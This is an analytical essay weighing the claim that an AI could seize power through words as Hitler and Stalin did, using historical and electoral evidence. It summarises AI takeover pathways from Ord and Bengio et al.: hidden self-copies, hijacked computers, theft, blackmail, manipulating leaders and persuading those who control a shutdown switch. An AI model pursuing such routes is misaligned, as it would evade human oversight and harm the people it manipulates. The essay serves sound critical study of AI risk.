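# The argument that conquerors and dictators ruled through words, and what it shows about AI

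## The argument and what it claims

People who worry that artificial intelligence could take power from humans often hear the objection that a computer program has no body, so it cannot carry a rifle or guard a prison. Some reply with the argument from dictators, which is that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan did not owe their power to their own physical strength either. They used words to get other people to do nearly all of the fighting, and an AI can produce words too.

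Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the argument briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on risks that could destroy humanity or its prospects. The passage also appears in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract published in Nautilus. Ord argues that an AI would not need robots to seize control, and he blames Hollywood and the media for the idea that it would. Without robots an AI can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but he writes that these are exactly what taking control requires. He argues that the most damaging people in history were not the strongest. On his account, Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each gained absolute power over a large part of the world by "using words to convince millions of others to win the requisite ...". An AI could therefore do without robots if it could "entice or coerce" people into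 doing its physical bidding.

Ord is writing about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would surpass human abilities in almost every domain. In 2020 he added that no AI system of the time could do what he was describing.

### The premises

Ord does not number his steps, and he leaves the last one for the reader to supply. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The people who gained the most power over others were not the physically strongest.
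2. They gained it by moving other people with words.
3. An AI without a robot body can produce words.
4. What sufficed for those rulers could suffice for an AI.

The conclusion is that an AI without a robot body could gain great power.

Ord's argument still involves physical force. He refers to "physical contests", which other people would have to win on the ruler's or the AI's behalf. He concludes that an AI needs no robots if it can get people to act physically for it. This doesn't establish that an AI could do so, and Ord uses the three rulers to make that plausible.

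The first premise is the safest of the four, and a very old one. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody's bodily strength is enough to make him secure. A century earlier, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* how a tyrant with two eyes, two hands and one body could hold down so many towns. He answered that the subjects lend the tyrant their own eyes and hands, and that a few favourites keep hundreds of others in line for a share of the spoils. David Hume, in his essay "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), thought that force always lies with the governed, because there are more of them, and that rulers have only opinion to rest on. He applied this even to despots, saying that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects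 like cattle but had to lead his own guards by their opinion. By opinion Hume meant, among other things, people's belief that obedience is to their advantage and their belief that the ruler has a right to command, which is much broader than agreement with a speech. None of these writers was considering a ruler without a body, such as an AI.

The argument depends more on its second and fourth premises, and the fourth makes a stronger claim about the past. The three rulers certainly *used* words, but the fourth premise requires that words were *enough*. Each ruler also had a living body, which followers could see and enemies could kill, as well as a life story and comrades of many years. If any of these contributed something that words alone could not, the rulers show that great power does not require great strength, but they do not yet show that it can be held without a body. Hitler is a counterexample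 to "only the strong can rule" but not, strictly, to "only someone with a body can rule", because he had one. The argument therefore also needs to claim that an AI could do without whatever else the ruler's body contributed, or find a substitute for it.

Ord's phrase about absolute control over large parts of the world also conflates different kinds of achievement. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the 80,000 Hours page for a podcast interview with him, gives some figures from his book. The Soviet Union covered 22 million square kilometres, 16% of the world's land, and the Mongol Empire at its height had 100 million people, around a quarter of humanity at the time. Neither total measures what one man won by talking, because the Mongol figure dates from the reign of Kublai Khan, Genghis Khan's grandson, and the Soviet state existed before Stalin led it.

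### Two conclusions

Readers can draw either a modest or a strong conclusion from the same premises. The modest conclusion is that lacking a robot body does not by itself rule out an AI gaining great power. This only removes one objection, since something else might still stop the AI. People may not trust it, for example, or someone may switch it off. The strong conclusion is that an AI skilled enough with words would probably be able to gain great power. This is a forecast, which three famous examples cannot support.

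An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving one example, but it doesn't show how likely that thing is. If one person has swum the English Channel, then a human being can swim it, but a stranger on the beach learns almost nothing about his own chances. To estimate them, he would need to know how many people tried and how many turned back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people in the last two centuries were as persuasive as the three rulers, and that five of them came to rule a great power. Those five would prove that this is possible, but the success rate would still be only 1 in 20,000. Ord chose his examples because they had succeeded, and his passage leaves out the persuasive people who never gained power, so it doesn't show how often such people succeed.

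Ord mostly claims only that an AI could seize control. He says there appear to be plausible pathways to a takeover, and calls the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative". He sketches one pathway as a "lower bound for what is possible". In it, the AI hides thousands of backup copies of itself around the internet and takes over millions of insecure computers. It steals money from their owners' bank accounts and recruits people through blackmail, propaganda or pay. By then, he says, it would be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld, and much harder to eliminate. From there it might manipulate the leaders of major powers, or have the humans under its control use weapons of mass destruction. Ord points out that human hackers and criminals have already done everything in the opening stage using just the internet. That is fair evidence that each step is feasible, but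 weaker evidence that the whole sequence is. For example, if five independent steps each succeed half the time, all five will succeed about 3% of the time.

Much of this pathway involves hacking, which does not require anyone to listen to the AI. So the argument from dictators is only one part of Ord's case, and an AI without a body could still be dangerous if the argument failed. Elsewhere in the Nautilus extract, Ord comes close to the strong conclusion when he says that if AI systems were much more intelligent than us, we should not expect humanity to win the conflict. But he bases this on intelligence in general, comparing humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, and does not use Hitler and Stalin to support it.

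### What "using words" covers

People can use words to influence others in at least four different ways: persuasion, command, payment and threat. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or wants by communicating with them. For example, a woman explains to her brother why a six-week cough needs a doctor, and he makes the appointment. Command is getting someone to act by giving an order they follow because of who gives it, whether or not they agree with it. A junior nurse told by a head nurse to move a patient does so while privately thinking it a mistake. A householder uses payment when offering a neighbour's son £20 to mow the lawn. A landlord uses a threat when he writes that he will start eviction proceedings on Friday unless the rent arrives.

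In each case an onlooker would see only a sentence or two pass between the people, but each sentence depends on something different to work. The sister needs a brother who trusts her enough to listen, and the head nurse needs a hospital that has put her in charge. The householder needs the £20, or at least a boy who believes he will get it. The landlord needs a court that would back him. A machine that writes excellent sentences therefore has only part of what it needs to get people to act. Lies can make up for some of what is missing for a while, since an impostor can give orders and a bluffer can make threats he is unable to carry out.

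Ord's phrase "entice or coerce" covers more than persuasion. Enticing includes persuasion and payment, while coercing is mostly threat. His pathway has an example of each, with propaganda as persuasion, stolen money as payment and blackmail as threat. Command fits neither verb well. Nobody has enticed a conscript who marches because a sergeant told him to, and usually nobody is threatening him at that moment, even if he could be punished for disobeying. Dictators and conquerors get a great deal done through orders like this, and "convince millions" describes that poorly.

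A person first gains power by winning a following or an office, then exercises it by using that following or office. These two stages may need different things. A candidate for mayor has to persuade thousands of strangers to vote for her. Once she is mayor, she closes a road by signing a form, and the road crew puts out the barriers without having heard any of her speeches. The crew is part of her apparatus, the existing organisation of officials, soldiers or party members that carries out a ruler's orders.

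Evidence that dictators exercised power through words does not show that an AI could gain power that way. A dictator could move an army with a telegram because the army already obeyed him. An AI would start without that authority. It would have to build a following, receive authority from people who give it willingly, or attach itself to someone who already has an organization that carries out orders.

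### Other versions of the argument

Other writers make the same general point, but they differ considerably over which of these routes they have in mind. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which predates Ord's book, answers a slightly different objection from the one that an AI has no body. Alexander's imagined objector says that the AI is "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere", and that a lone human dropped among lions with nothing to build tools from would die, however clever. Alexander replies that a superintelligence (a mind much more intelligent than any human) would, unlike this human, have a whole civilisation around it to manipulate, socially or technologically. He warns against picturing an AI as a nerdy human, brilliant with machines and clueless about people, because persuasion is a skill like any other. His example is Hitler, who he says used oratory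 and an understanding of people's darkest prejudices to take over a continent. Alexander asks why we should expect a superintelligence to do worse than a far less skilled human.

He goes on to call Hitler a "lower-bound" on how bad superintelligent persuaders can be. His lower bound for programmers is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made a fortune starting from a post to an internet forum. This can be read as repeating Ord's claim that at least this much can happen. But the question about doing worse also suggests that more skill will bring at least as much success, which is closer to the strong conclusion. That inference holds only to the extent that skill explains Hitler's success. If his rise depended heavily on circumstances he did not control, a better speaker in other circumstances might fail. Alexander also raises the possibility, which he admits sounds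 silly, of a pattern of buzzes and hums that would hypnotise anyone who heard it, but no dictator is a precedent for that.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the same point without citing conquerors. At a conference in May 2023, shortly after announcing that he was leaving Google, he said that AI models could learn manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. Even if they cannot pull levers, he said, they can "get us to pull levers". In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports his example that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there. Hinton later made the reference explicit, telling CNBC that Donald Trump did not invade the Capitol but persuaded people to do it. Those remarks appear in Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*.

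If Hinton is right about the cause, the attack of 6 January 2021 is a clear case of words getting other people to act physically. It is a weak case of gaining power, because Trump was already a sitting president with an enormous following, and Congress went back to work that evening and confirmed his defeat. Hinton's worry in the CNBC remarks is about something smaller than conquest. He says that an AI that is not in control only has to persuade, so the kill switch matters less than the AI's powers of persuasion. Persuading the few people with access to the switch is much easier than persuading millions to go to war.

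The critic who quotes Ord at Cybernetic Forests answers that a language model puts words in statistically probable places and wants nothing. The critic thinks AI will not "decide" to persuade people into harm on a global scale any time soon, and that the people to watch are those who build and steer it. But the critic grants that machine-made language can sway people, and thinks something like it already does so through social media. The disagreement is therefore about whose aims the words would serve. The argument from dictators does not settle this, because it depends on the assumption that the AI pursues power. Ord defends that assumption separately, arguing that an agent trained to maximise reward has reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. The four premises would apply just as well to a company that used a persuasive model for its own ends.

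The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes an argument that doesn't involve a single ruler. In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, an essay for *The Economist*, he locates the danger of AI in language, which he calls the operating system of civilisation. He observes that fears of AI had so far focused on machines that use physical means to kill, enslave or replace people. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he says that humans are powerful because they can cooperate in very large numbers, and that information, above all shared myths and stories, connects so many strangers. On this view, an author of the stories could shape what people do without giving anyone an order. At Davos in January 2026 he went further and said that AI would take over everything made of words, including law, books and religion, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest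 Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

That claim is larger and vaguer than Ord's. A statute consists of words, but it binds people because judges apply it and police officers enforce it. A program that drafted better statutes than any lawyer would not gain a vote in parliament by doing so. At Davos, Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, which could hold property, run businesses and file lawsuits. Such recognition would give an AI the means to pay people and perhaps to command them, which eloquence alone does not. As a historical parallel, he told the story of King Vortigern of fifth-century Britain, who invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots and then lost the country to them. The story is a good warning about hired help, but it fits an argument about words less well because the mercenaries were soldiers.

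Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the most careful version of the argument on hierarchy, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They describe an AI's position in terms of affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. Their example of someone with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed. The example rather helps the argument from dictators, because words can be conveyed by very limited movement. Many such patients can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking one eyelid. An AI with internet access would have far more affordances, and they point out that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

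Bengio and colleagues reason that a rogue AI would have to rely on humans for anything physical, including the industry that supplies its energy and hardware, until robots become as dexterous and as common as people. But in a government or corporation with a strong hierarchy, it would only have to influence the leaders, who can influence everyone below them. Their example is an AI that persuades a dictator to further its goals "in exchange for technological or political advantages".

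Here the AI uses persuasion and payment to influence a dictator who already has a following, and he commands everyone else. This looks easier than Hitler's route of winning a following, but it makes the AI dependent on the dictator, who can go back on a bargain. Until the AI can manage without him, its power is limited to influencing him. Bengio and colleagues also note that some people are hard to persuade, so every approach risks leaking part of the plan, although an AI might spend a long time earning someone's trust before asking for anything. They give no probability of their own for such a catastrophe, writing that its likelihood is very difficult to ascertain and its severity would be extreme. They base their call for precaution on that combination and on surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. Their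 case requires more than a bare possibility of catastrophe, but it does not require the strong conclusion.

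## Hitler's speeches, his charisma and his appointment in 1933

Of the three rulers Ord names, Hitler fits the argument from dictators best. He had no fortune or famous family, had risen no higher than lance corporal in the army, and had never sat in a parliament or a cabinet before he became chancellor of Germany in January 1933. But he was unusually good at speaking to crowds. If skill with words was ever enough to bring someone to power, his is the most likely case.

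Hitler first tried to take power by force. In November 1923 he led the Beer Hall Putsch, a failed coup in Munich, and went to prison for it. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, by the political scientists Selb and Munzert (2018), describes how he then turned to elections. He reportedly told a Nazi fundraiser that outvoting the party's opponents might take longer than outshooting them, but that the opponents' own constitution would guarantee the result. He was paroled at the end of 1924 and relaunched the party in February 1925 with a speech so inflammatory that the Bavarian government banned him from speaking in public for two years. Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived, and several other states also banned him.

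The speaking bans look like good evidence that Hitler's speeches mattered. While they lasted, police reported smaller crowds at Nazi meetings, and the party did badly in several state elections. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Over the next six years Hitler made 455 public appearances before a total of at least 4.5 million people, and the Nazi vote rose from less than 3% in May 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

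But the economy could explain the timing just as well. The years of the bans were among the most prosperous of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between 1918 and 1933, and the Nazi surge came after the bans ended. The historian Richard J. Evans, in *The Age of Dictatorship*, attributes the Republic's destruction and Hitler's rise to the economic depression that began in 1929. By the national election of May 1928, Hitler had been free to speak in Bavaria for 14 months, and the party still did very poorly. That election isn't a clean test, though, because Prussia kept its ban until November 1928.

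### Charisma and the objection built on it

Many people would say that Hitler succeeded because he had charisma. In everyday speech the word means something like charm, but the German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, used it more precisely. He distinguished three reasons why people accept that someone has a right to give them orders. Under traditional authority, villagers may obey a chief because their grandparents obeyed his grandfather. Under legal authority, a driver pays a parking fine because the law entitles the council to collect it, whoever works there. Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief that a particular leader has exceptional personal qualities.

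In *Working Towards the Führer*, the historian Ian Kershaw (1993) summarises Weber's concept of charismatic authority and applies it to Hitler. Followers see greatness in the leader and believe he has a heroic mission. Such authority tends to arise in a crisis, when people look for an emergency solution. It is unstable because followers may lose faith if the leader fails to deliver, and because people start obeying offices instead of him if his rule settles into a routine of offices and regulations.

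Critics of the argument from dictators can therefore object that fluent speech is not enough if followers credit a person. If an unknown actor had memorized one of Hitler's speeches and delivered it perfectly in a Munich beer hall, the audience might have cheered, but it is hard to believe they would have marched behind the actor the next morning. Hitler's listeners heard the speech from a man who had won the Iron Cross in the war and gone to prison for the cause. An AI could write a better speech, but it has no such past. Because Hitler had more than his words, the fourth premise of the argument, that what sufficed for the rulers could suffice for an AI, would then be false.

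Kershaw's account of the Nazi party supports the objection. He argues that from the mid-1920s, being a loyal Nazi simply meant following Hitler, and the party's mission did not exist as a doctrine separate from him. In 1930 Hitler allegedly told Otto Strasser, a party dissident, "For us the Idea is the Führer". Another speaker could not have led the party just by adopting the same ideas.

Personal ties mattered too. In December 1932 Gregor Strasser, Otto's brother and the head of the party's organisation, suddenly resigned, and the party might have split. Hitler appealed to the party's regional leaders, the Gauleiter, many of whom were old comrades, and they backed him. He used words to persuade them, but an eloquent stranger saying the same things would probably have failed.

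People who argue that Hitler's words won him support, and people who object that his charisma did, both assume that he won people over in person. Selb and Munzert tested whether his appearances won any votes.

### What a visit from Hitler did to the vote

Selb and Munzert started from a scholarly edition of Hitler's speeches and recorded where and when each public appearance took place. They estimated crowd sizes from police reports or, where none survived, from newspapers. The smallest crowd was 400 people in a gym in the town of Hersbruck, and the largest was about 100,000 at a Hamburg sports field. The total of 4.5 million counts people each time they attended, but it leaves out 93 appearances for which no estimate exists.

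Hitler chose where to go, and he tended to visit populous places, where the Nazis usually did worse than in the countryside. Simply comparing the places he visited with the places he didn't would therefore have made his speeches look harmful to the party even if they had no effect.

So Selb and Munzert paired each county Hitler visited with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit. They calculated that likelihood from the number of voters, the earlier Nazi vote, the strength of the local party, how close the party was to gaining or losing a seat, and the distance to an airfield. They also took account of whether Hitler had been there before an earlier election, and whether Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker, had been there. A county counted as visited if its centre lay within 10 kilometres of a speech. They left out counties just outside that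 circle, since people there could easily have travelled to hear him.

Finally, they compared how much the vote had changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the Nazi vote share rises from 10% to 25% in a visited county, and from 12% to 26% in its partner. The visited county has gained 15 points and the partner 14, so the estimated effect of the visit is 1 point. The two counties can start at different levels, but the method works only if their vote shares would have changed by the same amount without the visit.

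Selb and Munzert did this for the four parliamentary elections from September 1930 to March 1933, comparing each with the one before (for 1930, that was the election of May 1928). They also compared the two rounds of the presidential election of 1932. In their appendix, Selb and Munzert give the estimates for the matched counties, measured in percentage points of everyone entitled to vote:

| Election, compared with the previous one | Change in similar counties Hitler did not visit | Extra change in counties he visited | Standard error of the extra change |
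|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +12.7 | +0.4 | 1.2 |
| April 1932, presidential runoff | +4.0 | +1.2 | 0.5 |
| July 1932 | +19.3 | −2.3 | 0.9 |
| November 1932 | −4.9 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| March 1933 | +11.1 | +0.5 | 0.7 |

The standard error shows how uncertain each estimate is. If the matching worked, the true effect should lie within about two standard errors of the estimate. For September 1930, that range runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of nearly 3, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The estimate for November 1932 is much more precise, and makes a gain of more than about 1 point unlikely.

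Only the presidential runoff shows a clear gain, of between 0.2 and 2.2 points. The incumbent, the elderly field marshal Paul von Hindenburg, had won 49.5% in the first round to Hitler's 30.1%. He then limited the second campaign to six days and did not campaign himself. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances around the country, as many as five in a day. Selb and Munzert think the speeches may have won votes here because the campaign was one-sided and left little time for the effect to wear off. The gain was still far too small to change the result, and the estimate rests on only 26 pairs of counties.

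The Nazis made their greatest advance in the July 1932 election, after the period in which Hitler drew about 3.2 million of his 4.5 million listeners. Yet they gained less in the counties he visited than in similar counties he did not. His speeches may have put people off, but it seems more likely to me that the visited counties differed in some way the matching missed. That possibility is an equally good reason to be wary of the gain in the runoff.

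Selb and Munzert also checked whether several visits or bigger crowds made a difference, and found no sign that they did. They found a hint of a very local effect in 1930, the only election for which they could use results from individual municipalities. The estimated gain within 5 kilometres of a speech was 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.5, and it faded with distance.

In September 1930, turnout rose 2.4 percentage points less in counties Hitler had visited than in similar unvisited ones, and the Communists seem to have suffered most. Selb and Munzert connect this with the violence that Nazis used around their events to intimidate opponents. If they are right, the clearest effect of Hitler's early visits was to keep other parties' voters at home, and his followers' violence contributed to this at least as much as his speeches did.

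### What the comparison leaves out

The study measures only the extra effect of a visit, which is less than its headline result may suggest. Suppose newspaper reports of Hitler's speeches raised the Nazi vote by 10 points in every county in Germany, and a visit added 1 more point where he spoke. A visited county would gain 11 points and its unvisited partner 10. Comparing them would show only the 1-point difference and leave out the 10 points that both counties gained from his words.

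So the method measures the added effect of a visit, not the effect of all Nazi messages. Selb and Munzert write that they are examining Hitler's appearances "on top of other campaign activities". Much of the Nazi gain is left to explain, since the party's vote rose by 19.3 points between 1930 and July 1932 in matched counties that he did not visit.

They give reasons to doubt that his speeches reached those counties through the media. He had no access to radio, most of the press was hostile, the party's national paper sold few copies, and German newspapers were mostly regional. These are good reasons to doubt that a speech in Hamburg moved voters in Bavaria the following week, but they don't rule out a slower effect, because hostile coverage could still have made him better known. Voters who had never heard Hitler could also see the words "Hitler movement" beside the party's name on the ballot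 paper.

Less famous Nazis also held meetings all over the country. Selb and Munzert cite two earlier studies, by Dieter Ohr and by Dee Wernette, which found that the Nazi vote grew more where the party held more local events. This is weaker evidence than a matched comparison, because the party may have held more events where its support was already growing. But it is possible that thousands of ordinary speakers did more for the party than Hitler did.

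These findings support the modest conclusion of the argument from dictators but count against the strong one. If being in the room added so little, an AI would lose little by not being there, which helps the modest conclusion. The strong conclusion is that enough skill with words would probably bring power, yet the most famous orator of the century added only about a percentage point to the vote in his best campaign. Selb and Munzert put more weight on circumstances that a more gifted speaker could not have produced, such as mass unemployment, voters' detachment from the established parties, and weak support for democracy among the public and the elite.

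### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

Radio offers a better test of messages that reach people at a distance. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas where people could receive radio broadcasts with areas where reception was poor. Before 1933 the Weimar government broadcast political news in its own favour, and the growth of Nazi support slowed in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor, the Nazis broadcast their own propaganda, and radio helped them in the campaign for the March 1933 election.

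Nobody in the party had become a much better speaker between November and March, but different people now decided what listeners heard. Much else also changed, including Hitler's office and the treatment of his opponents, but those changes reached areas with poor reception too, so they can't easily explain why areas with radio moved differently. Some of the effect may still have come from his new position, since listeners may give more weight to a chancellor than to a candidate.

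Adena and colleagues also found that once the Nazis controlled the radio, their antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. The broadcasts seem to have strengthened existing views more than they created new ones.

The Nazis' exclusion from radio also helps explain why Hitler travelled so much to speak in person. Eugen Hadamovsky, a Nazi broadcasting official, wrote in 1933 that the party had been shut out of the media and could reach the masses only through ever larger rallies. He was a propagandist who wanted the party's rise to sound heroic, but Adena and colleagues' evidence on radio fits his claim that the party was shut out.

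Hitler gained control of German radio by taking office, so radio cannot explain how he came to office. A persuasive AI would also need access to an audience. It might write the best political broadcast ever made, but someone else would decide whether to transmit it. An AI that already talks to millions of users has a channel, though the company that runs it can change what it says or switch it off.

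### How Hitler became chancellor

Voters never gave Hitler a majority. The Nazis became the largest party in July 1932, but when he demanded the chancellorship that August, Hindenburg refused. In November the party lost about two million votes and fell to 33%. Its funds were low, and Strasser resigned in December. A few more months like these might have ended Hitler's chances of taking power.

By then, the choice of chancellor had moved from parliament to President Hindenburg. No government could find a stable majority, so chancellors ruled through his emergency decrees and needed his confidence above all. He was 85 and relied on a small circle of advisers, so anyone who wanted to be chancellor had to win over Hindenburg and these few men.

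One of those men was Franz von Papen, a conservative aristocrat who had been chancellor for part of 1932. He had lost the post to General Kurt von Schleicher and wanted to bring him down. On 4 January 1933 Papen met Hitler privately at a banker's house in Cologne. The two sides kept talking through the month and brought in Hindenburg's son. Papen proposed a government with Hitler as chancellor, Papen as vice-chancellor and conservatives in most of the ministries. Hindenburg disliked Hitler but accepted the plan, and appointed him on 30 January. Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet. When an acquaintance warned Papen about Hitler, Papen reportedly replied that the conservatives had hired him.

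Persuasion played a part in Hitler's appointment, but it was little like a mass rally. Papen did much of the talking to Hindenburg, and he offered Hitler a bargain that would give Hitler office and bring Papen back into government with a mass party's support. This worked partly because Papen thought he could control Hitler. Bengio and colleagues imagine an AI taking a similar route, influencing a few people at the top of a hierarchy by offering them something they want.

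Hitler's public following still mattered because it was what he had to offer Papen, who would have had no reason to court the leader of a party with 3% of the vote. Hitler even campaigned with men like Papen in mind. In January 1933 he made 16 appearances for a regional election in the small state of Lippe. An earlier study that Selb and Munzert cite found no evidence that the appearances won votes there. The Nazis still came first, and they presented the result as proof of a comeback while the talks with Papen were going on.

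Violence also strengthened Hitler's position. The SA, the party's paramilitary force, had more than 400,000 men by the summer of 1932, and they regularly fought Communists in the streets. On 17 July the SA marched through a working-class part of Altona, near Hamburg, and 18 people died in the shooting that followed. In early December an army officer reported to Papen's cabinet on a war game, concluding that the army and police could not keep order if the Nazis and the Communists both rose against the state. His report helped end Papen's chancellorship, and it gave conservatives a reason to want Hitler, as the SA's leader, inside the government instead of fighting it.

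Once Hitler was chancellor, his party could use the state's force as well as its own. Hermann Göring, one of the two other Nazis in the cabinet, took charge of the Prussian police and enrolled SA men as auxiliaries. After a fire at the parliament building in February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. Even then, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote in the March election. Later that month, parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament's consent. The Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding, and SA men stood in and around the hall during the vote.

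This is compatible with Ord's point that Hitler got other people to fight for him. But "using words to convince millions" describes only part of what happened. He also needed a deal with a few powerful men, made under the threat of violence from his private army. An AI that copied only his oratory would be copying the factor with the least measurable effect.

### Officials who did not wait for orders

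After 1933 Hitler needed few words to run the country. Kershaw writes that he hated paperwork and rarely intervened in ordinary government. According to one of his former adjutants, Hitler usually appeared shortly before lunch, and at his mountain retreat he did not leave his room before two in the afternoon. The adjutant sometimes got decisions from him on important matters without Hitler asking to see the files. In October 1938 the head of the Reich Chancellery, the main link between Hitler and the ministries, had to beg for an appointment to discuss urgent business. He had not been able to report in detail for almost seven weeks.

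According to the London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox*, Werner Willikens, state secretary in the Prussian agriculture ministry, told agricultural officials from across Germany in February 1934 that Hitler found it hard to order from above everything he meant to achieve. Each of them therefore had a duty, he said, to "work towards him in the spirit of the Führer", which meant guessing what Hitler wanted and starting to do it.

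Kershaw explains that invoking Hitler's name was the way to get ahead, and that opposing his known aims was incompatible with a career. Hitler's goals were also vague enough for many people to attach their own ambitions to them. Doctors who had long wanted compulsory sterilisation, for example, found in 1933 that the new government would allow it. Hitler did not have to persuade them. His authority gave them permission, and competition among them drove much of what followed.

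Kershaw's examples show how little Hitler needed to say. He authorised the killing of mentally ill and disabled people by signing a few typed lines on his private notepaper, and by mid-1941 the programme had killed more than 70,000 people. He told his regional leaders in the annexed parts of Poland only that he wanted to hear in ten years' time that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to report success first. In 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. When others objected that Hitler should be consulted, Greiser replied that he did not think it necessary to ask Hitler again.

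Hitler was more than a figurehead. Kershaw notes that he expressly approved the pogrom of November 1938, which Goebbels had instigated, and that he constantly interfered in military decisions during the war. But ruling by hints gave him less control over the details. The race between Forster and Greiser, for example, was allegedly the opposite of what he wanted.

Officials who saw only a typed note from Hitler were trying to please a man who could already promote or ruin them, and whose aims they had known for years. They would have ignored the same note from anyone else. An AI that already held Hitler's position might also be able to rule with very few words, and its lack of a body would hardly matter to such officials.

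### Does charisma need a human being?

Weber's definition weakens the charisma objection. For Weber, charismatic authority depends on how followers regard the leader, so even a fraud has it for as long as people believe in his gifts. Weber also thought that charisma could pass from a person to an office. Many Catholics believe that a priest can give a valid blessing because he has been ordained, even if he is dull and speaks poorly. Kershaw points out that such arrangements are a compromise with charisma in its pure form, but they show that followers can see exceptional powers in something other than one person's character.

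Most Germans who believed in Hitler had never met him. They believed in an image that other people helped to build and protect. Kershaw argues that Hitler had to stay out of party quarrels and away from unpopular policies to avoid damaging that image. Ordinary supporters could believe in him without knowing the real man, and their distance from him may even have helped. An AI could benefit from the same process if people thought it had a heroic character, whether or not it did.

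An AI would have difficulty winning a following as Hitler did. His supporters thought that he had shared their war and their humiliation and had risked his life for Germany, and nobody could believe this of something they knew to be a machine. An AI might pretend to be human, but then its following would depend on nobody finding out. Or it might be admired as a machine, for its knowledge or for never wanting a bribe. Weber's charismatic leader has to keep proving himself, and an AI that cured diseases or made its supporters rich might do that better than most politicians.

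Hitler would be harder to replace among the people closest to him. A voter could support him because of a poster and a neighbour's opinion, but the Gauleiter who had to choose between him and Strasser in December 1932 had worked with him for years, and some owed him their careers. If they had left, he would have had far fewer people to campaign for him.

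## Stalin's command through appointments and written orders

Stalin spoke quietly, with a strong Georgian accent, and his speeches rarely moved audiences. He rose through an administrative job in the Communist Party's central office, and later ran the Soviet Union largely from his desk. He used words in nearly everything he did, but most of them were in office writing, such as lists of names for vacant posts, agendas, telegrams and notes in the margins of other people's reports.

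Stalin owed his power no more to wealth or strength than Hitler did. His biographer Stephen Kotkin says in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, that from his late teens to his late thirties Stalin was a penniless revolutionary without a job, in and out of prison and Siberian exile. *Just like that* (Fitzpatrick, 2018) describes the Stalin of Kotkin's second volume as pockmarked and physically unimpressive yet charismatic, and as undeterred by the prospect of mass bloodshed, though he has no interest in taking part in it.

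### The General Secretary

Stalin took over an organisation that other people had mostly built. Lenin's Bolsheviks seized power in 1917, won a civil war, shut down the other parties and got used to running their own party by orders from above. In 1921 they banned factions, so any group that organised against the leadership was breaking party rules. Stalin played a respectable part in this, as a member of the Central Committee (the party's governing body) from 1912 and as a political commissar in the civil war.

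In April 1922 the Central Committee made Stalin General Secretary, in charge of the party's staff. Siegelbaum writes in *Lenin's Succession* that the Secretariat was not especially prestigious then, and that Stalin seemed to lack the brilliance and rhetorical skill people expected of a party leader. Leon Trotsky, his defeated rival, also remembered the post as more technical than political in *Stalin's Victory* (1929).

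As General Secretary, Stalin had influence over appointments, which he could turn into votes. His office recommended provincial party secretaries, who had a large say in which delegates their provinces sent to the national congress. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which chose the General Secretary. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of power. Stalin's office also prepared papers for the Politburo, the small committee that made the main decisions, so he knew its agenda early and could line up allies. Rees writes in *Leaders and Their Institutions* that Trotsky complained repeatedly between 1923 and 1925 that Stalin and his allies settled key decisions before the Politburo met.

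### Lenin's warning

Lenin had his first stroke less than two months after Stalin's appointment. In December 1922, as Lenin's health worsened, the Central Committee put Stalin in charge of enforcing the doctors' orders. A few Politburo members then agreed with the doctors that Lenin could dictate for five to ten minutes a day, but could not have visitors or expect replies. Lenin dictated a warning that Stalin had gathered unlimited authority and might not use it carefully. In January he added that Stalin was too rude for the post and that the comrades should find a way to remove him. Kotkin has questioned whether Lenin dictated these notes, but the party's leaders treated them as his.

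Lenin's widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, handed the notes over in May 1924, four months after his death. The leaders had them read aloud to groups of congress delegates but did not publish them. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, two senior Politburo members who feared Trotsky more than Stalin, argued for keeping Stalin, and he stayed. Stalin's opponents went along with the secrecy. Boris Souvarine's biography of Stalin, on the Marxists Internet Archive, describes a tacit agreement among all the main antagonists to hide disputes that might discredit the party, which let Stalin intrigue unhindered.

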